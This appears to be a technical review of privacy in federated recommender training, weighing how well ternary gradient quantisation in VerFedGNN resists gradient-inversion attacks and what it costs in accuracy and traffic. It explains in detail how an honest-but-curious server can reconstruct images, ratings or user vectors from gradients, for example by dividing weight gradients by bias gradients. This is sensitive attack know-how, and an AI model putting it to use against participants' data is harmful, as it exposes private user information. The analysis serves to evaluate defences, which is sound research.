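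The number of rounds an attacker needs depends on what it is trying to learn. It can distinguish an entry of 0.2 from a zero as soon as it sees a non-zero output, which takes 15 rounds on average at R = 3. Distinguishing 0.2 from 0.3 with a 5% chance of error either way requires averaging over roughly 730 rounds. Comparing whole rows takes fewer rounds than comparing single entries, because every entry contributes some evidence.

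A fellow participant can do this averaging without storing any uploads. With ordinary gradient steps, the total change in a user's embedding since the start of training is minus the learning rate times the sum of all the quantised gradients. If there are only two companies, the film service can subtract its own contribution and divide by the number of rounds to get the bookshop's average. VerFedGNN makes this harder by using Adagrad, which divides each step by a running measure of the size of earlier gradients. The film service would have to undo that division for each parameter, while the server's operator can average the uploads directly.

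In real training, x changes along with the model, fastest at the start, so the attacker recovers an average gradient for the whole period and can't tell what any single round's gradient was. That average is still informative because the customer's ratings stay the same and the same books contribute to every gradient.

Partial participation also makes a company's gradient vary with who else takes part. When some companies skip a round, Mai and Pang scale up the contributions of the rest to estimate the missing ones. An attacker can average over this variation too, given enough rounds.

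Random projection might offer more lasting protection. The server chooses the random matrix at the start, and the companies use it in every round. The errors it causes in the sums that companies exchange follow the same pattern each time and carry over into the gradients. Averaging over many rounds removes the quantiser's noise but probably leaves much of this distortion in place, so an attacker would still get a distorted version of the customer's gradient.

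## How well attacks work on quantised gradients

Mai and Pang tried one attack on VerFedGNN's quantised gradients, in which the attacker searches for a set of fake users whose gradient rows add up to the victim's. They ran it on MovieLens-1M against the same three systems as in their embedding test. For the ternary gradients, the attacker first rescales the sums to lie between −1 and 1.

| Films covered by fake users | FedPerGNN: precision, recall | FedSage+: precision, recall | VerFedGNN: precision, recall |
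|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.083, 0.009 | 0.238, 0.012 | 0.053, 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.103, 0.011 | 0.278, 0.012 | 0.068, 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.106, 0.012 | 0.149, 0.012 | 0.062, 0.004 |

(Mai and Pang print a recall of 0.0018 for FedPerGNN at 80% coverage. Their F1 score of 0.021 fits 0.0118, so that is probably a misprint.)

VerFedGNN had the lowest precision at every level of coverage, and Mai and Pang conclude that ternary quantisation significantly lowers the risk. But the attack barely worked on any of the systems, so these results can't show how much quantisation hides. Even with FedSage+, which sends its gradients without protection, the attacker found only 1.2% of the interactions, or about two films for a user who had rated 166, the average in the full dataset. In their test on embeddings, Mai and Pang let the attacker name at most three films per company, and a similar limit here would explain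 the low recall.

The three systems also differ in much more than their gradients. FedSage+ generates embeddings for missing neighbours, while FedPerGNN shares real ones, so their models learn different things and produce different gradients. Mai and Pang also list FedPerGNN among the systems that perturb or encrypt gradients, so it isn't an unprotected baseline. A cleaner test would compare VerFedGNN with and without the quantiser. Mai and Pang made this comparison for random projection but not for quantisation.

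With 166 ratings per user and 3,952 films, an attacker who picked a film at random would be right 4.2% of the time. The 5% to 7% for VerFedGNN is only slightly higher, which is encouraging. The 28% for FedSage+ is well above random guessing, but an attacker could do better without any gradients. The most-rated film in the dataset, *American Beauty*, has ratings from 3,428 of the 6,040 users, so naming it for everyone would be right 57% of the time.

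### What the attacker left unused

Mai and Pang's attacker uses one set of gradients from a single round. It treats the ternary row as an approximate copy of the true row and looks for the nearest sum. An attacker who knows how the quantiser works can do better, because the quantiser never reverses a sign or changes a zero.

In the earlier example, the victim rated books A and B, and the true row is (−1, −1). Suppose the film service has found the exact rows of its fake accounts by averaging over many of them, and then receives (−3, 0) for the victim. The first entry of the true row must be negative. Of the seven possible sets of books, only A and A + B have a negative first entry, so the service can rule out the other five after one message. If a later message is (0, −3), the second entry must be negative too, which rules out A alone and leaves A + B, the correct set.

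If the victim's row doesn't change, the film service has a 75% chance of seeing both entries within five rounds, and a 97% chance within ten. Looking for an exact match in a single round succeeded once in 243 attempts. With VerFedGNN's clipping at 0.5, each entry appears half as often, and the film service would need about 20 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing both.

A real catalogue is harder to attack. Six entries have only 64 patterns of plus and minus signs, so thousands of sets would share each pattern, and the attacker would also have to use how often each entry appears. That takes many more rounds, and the model changes during them. Still, the attacker who got the low scores in the table ignored most of the available evidence.

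### Early tests on images

Most attacks on quantised gradients have used pictures rather than ratings. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the gradient inversion method that many of them build on. The method starts its search from a random picture and a random label. On small pictures and simple networks, it recovered the originals almost pixel for pixel. It also recovered sentences nearly word for word.

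Zhu and colleagues then tried several defences on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and checked whether the recovered pictures were still recognisable:

| Gradient sent | Model accuracy | Did the attack work? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.3% | yes |
| 16-bit floating-point numbers | 76.1% | yes |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | no |
| With Gaussian noise of variance 0.001 | 73.3% | yes |
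| With Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 | 45.3% | no |

A 16-bit floating-point number keeps about three significant digits, which is enough for the attack to work. The 8-bit integers stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. In *PRECODE*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021) proposed a random layer inside the network as a defence and compared it with adding noise and with dropping small gradient entries. They left out quantisation because of the accuracy loss that Zhu and colleagues had reported.

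The large accuracy loss at eight bits probably came more from how the gradients were rounded than from the number of bits. TernGrad had already trained image models in 2017 with only three possible values for each gradient entry. Deterministic rounding, for example, can set a large share of the small entries to zero.

Ovi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Mixed Precision Quantization to Tackle Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, quantised some layers of a small image network to 8 bits and others to 16, and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The attack recovered a picture from ordinary gradients within 40 steps, but had recovered nothing from the quantised ones after 450.

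The server can undo this protection, because it has to convert the integers back into ordinary gradients before it can average the updates. Ovi and colleagues show a picture recovered from converted gradients, and the only damage is faint noise in the background. The attack that failed after 450 steps had tried to match the quantised gradients without converting them first. The defence therefore does very little against an honest-but-curious server.

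Choosing a quantisation mode separately for each layer might hinder an eavesdropper. Ovi and colleagues point out that if each layer can use any of m modes, an outsider who has learned the range of the gradients must try up to m^L combinations for a network with L layers. Their network, LeNet-5, has five layers with parameters, so three modes would give 243 combinations, which a computer could try in turn. Encrypting the connection, as Chai and colleagues did with TLS, protects against the same eavesdropper far better.

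### Attackers who allow for the quantiser

Random quantisation is harder to undo, because the server can't convert a 0 back into the number it replaced. But gradient inversion doesn't need the original numbers. Write g for the true gradient, Q for its quantised version and g(X) for the gradient of a guessed picture X. If the quantiser is right on average, then averaging over its random draws gives

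E‖g(X) − Q‖² = ‖g(X) − g‖² + total variance of Q

The variance of the quantisation noise doesn't depend on the attacker's guess, so on average the true picture still gives the smallest distance, and the attacker can run the usual search on the quantised gradient. The noise matters because the attacker sees only one random draw, or a few, and a wrong picture may happen to fit that draw better.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, built an attack for this situation. Their server is honest but curious, and it can also use public data and ready-made networks, such as one trained to remove noise from photographs. It works in four steps:

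1. It works out the picture's label from the gradient, chooses a starting picture and compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, for example by shrinking the picture.
2. It expands the list back into a picture and computes the gradient this would produce.
3. It adjusts the list to bring that gradient closer to the quantised one.
4. When the search ends, it expands the list a final time and cleans up the result.

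The compression in step 1 helps because the attacker has fewer unknowns to find from the same number of noisy gradient entries. As a rough estimate, if the gradient depended linearly on the picture, the best fit would absorb a share of the noise equal to the number of unknowns divided by the number of parameters. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 unknowns, and LeNet-5 has about 62,000 parameters for pictures of this size, so the share is 5%. Halving the picture's width and height leaves 768 unknowns and cuts the share to 1.2%.

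The next table applies this to QSGD, which uses the gradient's length as its scale. The table lists the ratio of the squared size of the noise left in the fit to that of the signal, assuming all gradient entries are equally large.

| Quantiser | 3,072 unknowns | 768 unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (255 levels) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 bits (15 levels) | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Ternary (3 levels) | 12 | 3 |

These numbers are only a guide, because real networks aren't linear and real gradients are uneven. They suggest that 8-bit random quantisation offers almost no protection, that 4 bits is borderline, with the outcome depending on whether the picture is shrunk, and that ternary values hide a single picture fairly well in a single round. If the participant sent a gradient for the same picture again, with fresh random draws, the attacker could average the two and halve each number.

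Yue and colleagues attacked QSGD and top-k sparsification, which sends only the largest gradient entries. They conclude that neither is an effective defence, and that nobody should treat privacy as a by-product of compression. That is a fair criticism of designs such as the mixed-precision one, which rely on rounding and on the failure of one particular attack, but not of Mai and Pang's, who chose ternary quantisation for its privacy guarantee.

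The clean-up in step 4 uses a prior, which is knowledge of what natural photographs usually look like, to fill in detail lost from the gradient. This makes a success harder to interpret, because some of the detail may come from the prior and be wrong. But a reconstruction can get many pixels wrong and still show what was in the picture. Yue and colleagues designed a second attack that aims only to recover this content, and they warn that the usual pixel-based scores can miss the leak.

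### When the server chooses the weights

Tampering with the model lets an attacker extract much more information from a gradient. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that keeps the network's structure unchanged but chooses the weights it sends to participants.

The attack uses a property of fully connected layers. Each neuron in such a layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, adds a number called the bias, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Suppose only one picture in a batch makes a certain neuron respond. Let x be the layer's input from that picture, and let c be how strongly the error depends on the neuron. The gradient is then c·x for the neuron's weights and c for its bias, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly.

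The server in ARES gives every neuron in a layer the same weights but a different bias. The shared weights give each picture a single score, and the biases set thresholds on that score. With enough neurons, most pictures fall alone between two neighbouring thresholds. Subtracting the gradients of the two neighbouring neurons isolates such a picture's contribution, and dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers the layer's input. In most image networks this layer comes after several others, so the recovered input is an intermediate signal, not the picture itself. ARES then looks for the simplest image that fits this signal, where "simplest" means having a compact description, like a photograph stored as a JPEG.

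Gong and colleagues measure success by PSNR, a logarithmic score in decibels. At 20 decibels the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and at 40 it is a hundredth. On unprotected gradients from batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, ARES reached 105 decibels, which means an essentially perfect copy, while an earlier attack of the same kind, *Robbing the Fed*, reached 17.

Reconstructions from quantised gradients improved as the number of bits increased, and ARES stayed ahead of the earlier attack. Its PSNR was about five times as high on a convolutional network, the usual type for images, and 1.35 times as high on a fully connected one. PSNR is measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale, so a fivefold lead means a very large difference in error. The much smaller lead on the fully connected network is harder to interpret as a failure of quantisation, since the older attack already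 suits networks that begin with a fully connected layer.

Coarse quantisation should most disrupt the division of weight gradients by the bias gradient. The fixed-scale ternary quantiser maps each of these gradients to −R, 0 or R, so their ratio is −1, 0 or 1, or undefined if the quantised bias gradient is zero. One neuron would then reveal at most the signs of a few inputs. An attacker could recover more by combining many neurons or many rounds.

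### How likely reconstruction is in practice

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory, even when gradients are sent at full precision. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct pictures from modern, well-tuned image systems, even when the gradient comes from a single picture. They tested several recent image classifiers and three object detectors, and assumed that the server already knew the labels. All three detectors resisted the attack under normal training, but one, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when participants trained it in inference mode, which is meant for making predictions.

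A failed attack is weak evidence by itself that a defence works, because the attacker may have searched badly. Valadi and colleagues therefore designed a test that doesn't depend on the search. They move in a straight line from a random picture to the true one and check at each step whether moving towards the true picture reduces the mismatch between gradients more than a random move of the same size. If it doesn't, the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow, and a better search of the same kind wouldn't help.

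The test also showed that low numerical precision in an attack can make a model look safer than it is. For YOLOv8-nano, the mismatch changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path, so an attack using 32-bit arithmetic failed, and the vulnerability appeared only with 64-bit arithmetic. Some reported defences may have worked because of similar details in the attacker's software.

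*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. From a single gradient, its server, also honest but curious, recovered 99.7% of the pictures in ImageNet batches of 64 and 94.7% in batches of 128, together with their labels.

Like ARES, the attack divides weight gradients by bias gradients, but the server sends an ordinary network with random weights. By chance, some neurons respond to only one picture in the batch. The server recovers those pictures, computes what each one contributed to the gradient, and subtracts it. A neuron that had responded to two pictures may now have only one left, so the server can recover that picture too. It repeats this until no neuron has exactly one picture left. To avoid subtracting something that isn't a real picture, the server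 first checks that the candidate would produce exactly the bias gradients it received.

The server recovers unusual pictures first, because they trigger neurons that rarely respond to anything else. The process can stall, and with batches of 256 ImageNet pictures, the server recovered only 17.5%. At a batch size of 128, it recovered every CIFAR-100 picture but fewer than 2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST.

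Both findings can be right because they concern different networks and different methods. Valadi and colleagues attacked deep networks built for accuracy, using methods that search for a matching picture. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi solved for the picture directly, in a network with only two layers. Their method requires a fully connected first layer, but modern image systems usually begin with other kinds of layer.

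Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's newer attack weakens one assumption in the feasibility study by Valadi and colleagues, who set aside attacks that solve for the data directly, partly because these typically need a server that tampers with the model. The newer attack needs no tampering, but it does need a network with the right first layer, a gradient from a single training step, and exact numbers. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used 64-bit arithmetic and did not try the attack on quantised gradients. Quantisation would probably make the attack much less effective, because it accepts a candidate only if the fit is almost perfect, and any error in a recovered picture carries over into every later subtraction.

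The feasibility study also leaves out learned priors, which Yue and colleagues used. A server with a prior trained on many similar pictures might recover images that the server in the study could not.

How well these attacks work already affects decisions about real projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that someone might be able to reconstruct patient data from the model's weights, and the project was not extended. The model used tables of patient records, and Valadi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their findings on images apply to other kinds of data.

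### From pictures to ratings

Recommenders differ from image networks in ways that both help and hinder the attacker. In the vertical setting, a bookshop using VerFedGNN sends six numbers for each customer, who may have rated any of 1,000 books, so the attacker has far more unknowns than numbers. The reverse is true for images, where thousands of parameters depend on each picture. Ternary quantisation should protect a customer's row better in a single round than it protects a photograph, because the noise can't average out within the row.

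A phone in the horizontal setting is more like the image case. Suppose it uploads 64 numbers for each of 100 films in plain matrix factorisation. These 6,400 numbers depend on only 164 unknowns: the user's 64-number vector and one error for each film. An attacker can estimate the user's vector from all the rows together, which would cancel much of the quantiser's noise.

The attacker's goal also differs, since recognising a face takes thousands of roughly correct pixels, while a single non-zero entry in a film's row can reveal that someone rated it. Zhu and colleagues noted the same leak in language models, where only the words in the training text receive non-zero gradients in the embedding table. They called it "shallow" because a list of words without their order doesn't reveal the sentence, but for a recommender the list of items is the private information. A defence judged successful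 on images can therefore still leave that list exposed.

Attackers can use priors for ratings as well as for photographs. Photographs tend to be smooth, and ratings cluster on popular items and on items that the same people like. The *American Beauty* example shows how much an attacker could gain from popularity alone. No test of VerFedGNN has used such knowledge to attack its quantised gradients.

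The division trick may be more dangerous for some recommenders than for image networks. Fed-NCF, the recommender that Yuan and colleagues attacked, feeds a user's vector and an item's vector side by side into a small neural network. All the examples on one phone have the same user vector p. If the phone takes a single training step on all of them, the part of a neuron's weight gradient that belongs to the user vector is

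c_1 p + c_2 p + … = (c_1 + c_2 + …) p

and the bias gradient is c_1 + c_2 + … . Their ratio is p, however many items the phone trained on. For example, if p = (0.5, 1) and two films contribute c = 0.3 and c = −0.1, the gradients are (0.1, 0.2) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, and dividing them gives (0.5, 1). The server doesn't need to find a neuron that responded to only one film, as it does with pictures, and it doesn't need a second round. With p and the item vectors, it can predict everything the user is likely to enjoy.

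Ternary quantisation would spoil this calculation for any single neuron, because the ratio could again be only −1, 0 or 1. But every neuron that responded carries the same vector p, so the server could still estimate p by combining them. The estimate's accuracy would depend on the number of neurons, the scale R and how many rounds the phone joins before its user's vector has changed much.

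## What quantisation costs in accuracy and saves in communication

The scale R affects privacy, upload size and training noise. A larger R lowers δ, which is 1/R, and turns more of the gradient into zeros, so there is less to send. But it also makes each number the server receives a worse estimate of the true one. The table gives figures for the MovieLens-1M user embeddings (6,040 rows of six numbers), assuming every gradient entry has size 0.1.

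| R | δ per round | Expected non-zero entries | Variance per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1,208 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 362 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 72 | 4.99 |

These figures are for a single round, and the gains can disappear over a whole training run. Averaging over T rounds divides the variance by T, so if noise limits the model, making the scale R ten times larger requires about ten times as many rounds. The company then sends the same total number of non-zero entries, the δs add up to the same T/R, and the model must be downloaded ten times as often. A larger R is therefore worthwhile only if training can tolerate the extra noise without running for longer.

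### The convergence bound

Mai and Pang prove a bound on how far the noise can hold training back. Let f be the total loss, x_t the shared parameters in round t, d the number of those parameters, K the number of layers in the graph network, N the number of users, and q the number of rows left after random projection. Up to a constant factor, after T rounds

min_t E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ (d R² + K (N + 1) L G / q) / log T

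The first term comes from the quantiser and the second from random projection. L and G are constants from the assumptions below. Where the gradient ∇f is zero, no small change to the parameters reduces the loss to first order. The theorem guarantees that the model comes close to such a point in at least one round. In a graph network, the model at that point may not be the best one.

The proof assumes that:

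1. An optimum exists, and each company's gradient changes at a limited rate as the shared parameters change.
2. The gradient also changes at a limited rate, L, as the sums of item embeddings from other companies change.
3. The squared size of each table of sums stays below G.
4. The squared bias of a company's gradient, plus its variance, is at most a constant times the squared size of the true gradient.

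The fourth assumption is the hardest to accept. It requires the bias to be zero wherever the true gradient is zero, but random projection distorts the sums however well trained the model is. The proof also leaves out the bias from clipping at 0.5.

Increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 10,000 only halves the bound. Doubling R quadruples the first term, and offsetting that would take 100 million rounds instead of 100. Real training is much less sensitive to R than the bound implies, partly because R² overstates the noise. For the user embeddings in the table, d R² is about 326,000 at R = 3, while the actual variances add up to about 10,500 and grow roughly in proportion to R.

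The slow rate also reflects the learning rate in the proof, which shrinks as 1/(t + 1). VerFedGNN instead uses Adagrad, which divides each step by the square root of the sum of squared gradients so far. If only one company contributes to a parameter, its first non-zero output moves that parameter by 0.05, the learning rate, and its second by 0.05/√2, whether R is 3 or 50. With Adagrad, a larger R therefore makes steps rarer but not longer, which probably helps the model cope with large scales.

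### Wang and Başar's condition on the noise

Wang and Başar make the stronger claim that, in their own system, quantisation does not reduce accuracy once training has converged. The claim assumes that the variance stays within a constant multiple of the input's squared size, a condition the ternary quantiser with a fixed R does not meet. At R = 3, the variance is 29 times x² for an entry of 0.1, 299 times for 0.01 and 2,999 times for 0.001. TernGrad's scale shrinks with the input, which would keep the total variance within √d − 1 times the input's squared length, but the privacy guarantee of δ = 1/R would no longer apply because it requires a fixed scale.

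The shrinking weights on neighbours' messages can probably make up for this. As long as every entry stays within R, its variance is at most R²/4. In the proof, the noise is multiplied by the squares of the weights, which have a finite sum, so even constant noise has a finite total effect.

This repair still requires the parameters to stay within R, and the proof that they remain bounded on average also has a gap. The learning rate is the product of two shrinking numbers, one of which is the weight on neighbours' messages. The proof requires the squares of each number to have a finite sum. The learning rates would then have a finite sum too, but the theorems require that sum to be infinite.

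Even a complete proof would not apply to VerFedGNN. In Wang and Başar's system, the noise in A's message shifts A's and B's parameters by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it cancels out of the average model. In VerFedGNN, the noise is in the gradients and goes directly into the shared parameters.

Wang and Başar's experiments do not measure how much accuracy quantisation loses either. In a test with handwritten digits, their method learned faster and more accurately than an older one, but both used the same quantiser and they did no run without it. In a smaller simulation, five sensors estimated an unknown quantity with R set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and larger values of R tended to make the estimate overshoot more before it settled. By their theorem, δ would be 2, 1 and 0.67 at these settings, so the first two give no privacy guarantee.

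### Rating errors

Mai and Pang measured accuracy by RMSE, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and real ratings. They tested three kinds of graph network: the graph convolutional network (GCN); the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how to weight each neighbour; and the gated graph neural network (GGNN), which learns how much of a node's old vector to keep at each layer. The table compares VerFedGNN at R = 3 with the same networks trained centrally on everyone's data.

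| Network | MovieLens-1M: central | VerFedGNN | Increase | BookCrossing: central | VerFedGNN | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.9108 | 0.9152 | 0.5% | 1.5820 | 1.5906 | 0.5% |
| GAT | 0.9062 | 0.9146 | 0.9% | 1.5478 | 1.5830 | 2.3% |
| GGNN | 0.9046 | 0.9076 | 0.3% | 1.6562 | 1.6962 | 2.4% |

The GCN's loss of 0.0044 on MovieLens-1M is more than three times the larger standard deviation over five runs, so it is probably real. The GGNN's loss of 0.0030 there could be due to chance. The GGNN's BookCrossing result is also doubtful, because the paper gives an identical RMSE and standard deviation for FedPerGNN with the GGNN, which suggests a copying error.

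These losses are small compared with the benefit of a graph. Central matrix factorisation, which does not use a graph, had an RMSE of 0.9578 on MovieLens-1M and 1.9972 on BookCrossing. For a company deciding whether to share neighbour data, a more useful comparison is FedSage, a federated method in which each company's graph leaves out the others' ratings. With the GCN, FedSage's RMSE on MovieLens-1M was 0.9268, higher than VerFedGNN's, so exchanging neighbour data more than made up for the noise. Mai and Pang do not report results for a company training alone.

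The losses in the table also have several causes. Random projection distorts the sums of item embeddings, clipping distorts large gradients, and each company has to estimate how many items a user rated elsewhere. Mai and Pang did not run VerFedGNN with only the quantiser switched off, so it is unknown how much of the 0.0044 is due to quantisation.

They did vary the random projection. Compressing the tables by a factor of 100 raised the RMSE of the GCN and GAT by about 0.5% on MovieLens-1M and 1.5% on BookCrossing, relative to no compression. But by their formula, a random matrix that keeps the number of rows the same still causes a squared error about equal to the squared size of the table. If they applied such a matrix in the uncompressed case, the comparison understates the total accuracy lost to projection. Training may still work despite such large errors because the model learns how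 much weight to give each layer, and can give less to the distorted ones.

The GGNN was the most sensitive to R, and the GAT was the least. This may be because the GGNN's gates add more shared matrices, and an error in a shared matrix affects every user's predictions, while an error in one user's embedding has a more local effect. Mai and Pang do not test this explanation.

On a much larger dataset of Yelp reviews, with almost 2 million users and 150,000 businesses, VerFedGNN with the GCN had an RMSE of 1.312, compared with 1.302 for central training and 1.41 for matrix factorisation. The loss relative to central training was 0.8%, similar to that on the smaller datasets.

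*SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later tested the horizontal setting, with one user per participant. It compared exact gradients with TernGrad's quantiser on four recommenders and five datasets. Ternary gradients raised the RMSE by 1.74% on average. More than half of the total increase came from MovieLens-25M, which has 25 million ratings, where the RMSE rose by 5% to 8% for three of the four recommenders. Eight-bit quantisation raised the RMSE by 1.29% on average, so reducing the gradients further to three values added less than half a percentage point.

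Accuracy sometimes fell further when the task was to predict the next item a user would choose. With SASRec, a recommender that learns from the order of a user's choices, the share of correct items in the top ten on MovieLens-1M fell from 47.2% to 44.3%. TernGrad's scale also usually adds less noise than a fixed R large enough for a privacy guarantee, so private ternary quantisation on phones would probably reduce accuracy by more than these results show.

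### Why Laplace noise did worse

Mai and Pang also replaced the quantiser with Laplace noise at ε = 1. This gave the GCN an RMSE of 0.9594 on MovieLens-1M, compared with 0.9152 for ternary quantisation at δ = 1/3. (The appendix prints R = 1/3, but the ternary results match those at R = 3.) Laplace noise erased the GCN's advantage over matrix factorisation. The GAT and GGNN lost less on MovieLens-1M, with RMSEs of 0.9318 and 0.9304. On BookCrossing, the GCN's RMSE rose from 1.5906 to 1.7360.

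Most of the difference probably comes from small entries, which the quantiser disturbs far less:

| Size of entry | Ternary variance, R = 3 | Laplace variance, scale 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 2 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.6 |

The ternary quantiser changes an entry of 0.01 to 0 in 299 rounds out of 300 and sends 3 in the remaining round. Laplace noise changes the same entry by an average of 1 in every round, and it also changes the embeddings of customers who have never used the company. If all entries were close to the clipping limit of 0.5, the quantiser would have little advantage.

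Adagrad trains more slowly when gradients are noisier, because noise increases the sum of squared gradients that it uses to shrink each step. For a gradient entry whose true value stays at 0.01, training is about 17 times slower in the long run with ternary gradients than with exact ones, and about 141 times slower with Laplace noise.

But ε = 1 and δ = 1/3 give about equal protection only when an attacker examines one entry in one round. Over a long training run, the ternary quantiser protects less because it occasionally exposes an entry completely. Suppose a customer's entry is either 0 or 0.01 throughout training, and the attacker wants to know which. After 300 rounds of ternary quantisation, an entry of 0.01 would have produced at least one non-zero output with probability 63%. If both values were equally likely beforehand, the attacker could guess correctly 82% of the time, compared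 with about 53% under Laplace noise.

The quantiser is more accurate here because it keeps zero entries at zero, which also makes it leak more. To disturb an entry of 0.01 as little as the quantiser does, Laplace noise would need a scale of about 0.12, which means ε ≈ 8. A fair comparison would measure the RMSEs at settings that give an attacker the same success over the whole of training. Mai and Pang's results show that their ternary setting is more accurate than their Laplace setting, but they don't show that ternary quantisation is more accurate at the same level of privacy.

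### Counting the bits

An exact gradient for the MovieLens-1M user embeddings contains 36,240 numbers, which take up 145 kilobytes at 32 bits each. After quantisation, the company can send either a 2-bit code for every number or a list of only the non-zero entries. Each item in the list needs 17 bits, 16 for its position in the table and one for its sign.

| Encoding | Size | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
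| 32-bit numbers | 145 kB | – |
| 2 bits per number | 9.1 kB | 16 times |
| List, average entry 0.5 | 12.8 kB | 11 times |
| List, average entry 0.1 | 2.6 kB | 56 times |
| List, average entry 0.01 | 0.26 kB | 560 times |

The lists assume R = 3. A list is shorter than the 2-bit code when less than about 12% of the entries are non-zero, which at R = 3 means an average size below 0.35. Since gradients usually shrink during training, the list should get shorter as well. Wang and Başar give a theoretical reduction of about 20 times, because an efficient code for three equally likely values needs 1.58 bits per number. The list can achieve a larger reduction because most of the values are zero.

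### Why total traffic fell by only about a third

Mai and Pang report that quantisation reduced VerFedGNN's total communication by a little over 30%, provided that random projection had already compressed the neighbour data at least fourfold. Total communication fell by much less than the size of the gradients because everything else stays at full precision, including the user embeddings each company downloads and the sums of item embeddings it sends to the others.

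The estimate below is for one of three companies on MovieLens-1M, with two layers, fivefold compression of the neighbour data and an average gradient entry of 0.1. It leaves out the network's small matrices.

| Message | Exact gradients | Quantised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Download of user embeddings | 145 kB | 145 kB |
| Sums sent to two other companies | 116 kB | 116 kB |
| Upload of gradients | 145 kB | 2.6 kB |
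| Total | 406 kB | 264 kB |

The saving is 35%, and would reach only 36% even if the upload were zero bytes. Without random projection, the sums would take up 580 kB and quantisation would save only 16%, so the saving depends on how much the neighbour data is compressed. The saving shrinks as more companies take part, because each one has to send its sums to every other. *GLASU*, a 2024 paper on training graph networks across organisations, also identifies the exchange of neighbour data as a source of significant communication overhead.

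In the Yelp test, the gradients account for little of the remaining traffic. Each company exchanged 660.9 MB per round when half the companies took part, and the total for all companies was 6,609 MB, which implies ten companies. A full-precision table of user embeddings, with 20 numbers per user, takes up 159 MB. Mai and Pang's cost formula includes two such tables in the download, one per layer, although one should be enough because the companies share only the starting embeddings. With five active companies and fivefold compression, the formula also includes neighbour data equivalent to two more tables. Together these take up 636 MB, leaving only about 25 MB, or 4%, for the quantised gradients. If this breakdown is right, a better gradient quantiser could save at most another 4%.

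Mai and Pang estimate that each company's transfer would take 89 seconds at 100 MB per second. That seems too long, since 660.9 MB would take less than seven seconds at that speed. They suggest updating only a twentieth of the users in each round, which would shrink the downloads and neighbour data as well as the uploads. At the same rate of compression, each company would exchange about 33 MB per round, but each user's embedding would receive fewer updates.

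Leaving out some companies in each round also saves traffic, because traffic per round is nearly proportional to the share that takes part. With half taking part, the GCN's RMSE was within 0.15% of its full-participation value on MovieLens-1M and within 0.7% on BookCrossing. If training does not need more rounds, halving participation saves more traffic than quantisation did.

Newer quantisers can make uploads very short. In a neural network test in *SSTQ* (2026), each participant sent a 20-bit privatised gradient per round, compared with 68 bits for SQKR, an earlier method. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.3% with SSTQ and 63.2% with SQKR. But participants still need an up-to-date model to compute their gradients, so a shorter upload doesn't reduce the download.

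*Feature-Indexed Federated Recommendation with Residual-Quantized Codebooks* (Han, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces both upload and download traffic by replacing each item's vector with a sum of vectors from shared lists called codebooks. The server groups similar items and gives each group a vector, then groups the remaining differences in the same way, for three levels in total. Participants exchange the codebooks instead of a separate vector for every item. The download is slightly larger than the upload because the server also sends each item's group numbers.

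On MovieLens-1M, the download was still 84% of the size of a full table of item vectors, because the method used 3,072 codebook vectors for 3,706 items. On a dataset of 9,332 books, it was 34%. The recommendations were better than those from ordinary federated matrix factorisation. On MovieLens-1M, the top ten included 14.4% of the items each user had chosen in the test data, compared with 12.6% for matrix factorisation. Part of this gain may come from item descriptions, which Han and colleagues processed with a language model to build one of the two sets of codebooks. Codebooks lack the ternary quantiser's built-in privacy guarantee, and the method adds Laplace noise to the item vectors for protection.

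## Low-bit quantisers built for a stronger guarantee

With plain ternary quantisation, any non-zero entry proves that the true value was not zero and reveals its sign. Most later designs remove this certainty by giving every possible output some chance of occurring, whatever the input. An attacker who sees a −3 then has evidence about the true value but no proof, as with a "yes" in the coin procedure for embarrassing questions.

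### A ternary quantiser with two settings

Jin and colleagues, whose 2023 paper also covers the randomised sign, proposed a ternary quantiser with two fixed settings, A and B. For an entry x between −c and c, with c < A < B, it outputs

- 1 with probability (A + x)/2B
- 0 with probability 1 − A/B
- −1 with probability (A − x)/2B

The server multiplies the output by B, which makes its expected value B × ((A + x) − (A − x))/2B = x, so the estimate is unbiased. Its variance is AB − x². On average, a fraction A/B of the entries are non-zero, and A controls how often the sign is wrong. Setting A equal to B removes the zeros and leaves the randomised sign.

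VerFedGNN clips entries at 0.5. The table gives the probabilities that the server receives −3, 0 and 3 under plain ternary quantisation at R = 3 and under this quantiser at A = 1 and B = 3.

| True entry | Plain ternary | A = 1, B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.17, 0.83, 0 | 0.25, 0.67, 0.08 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 |
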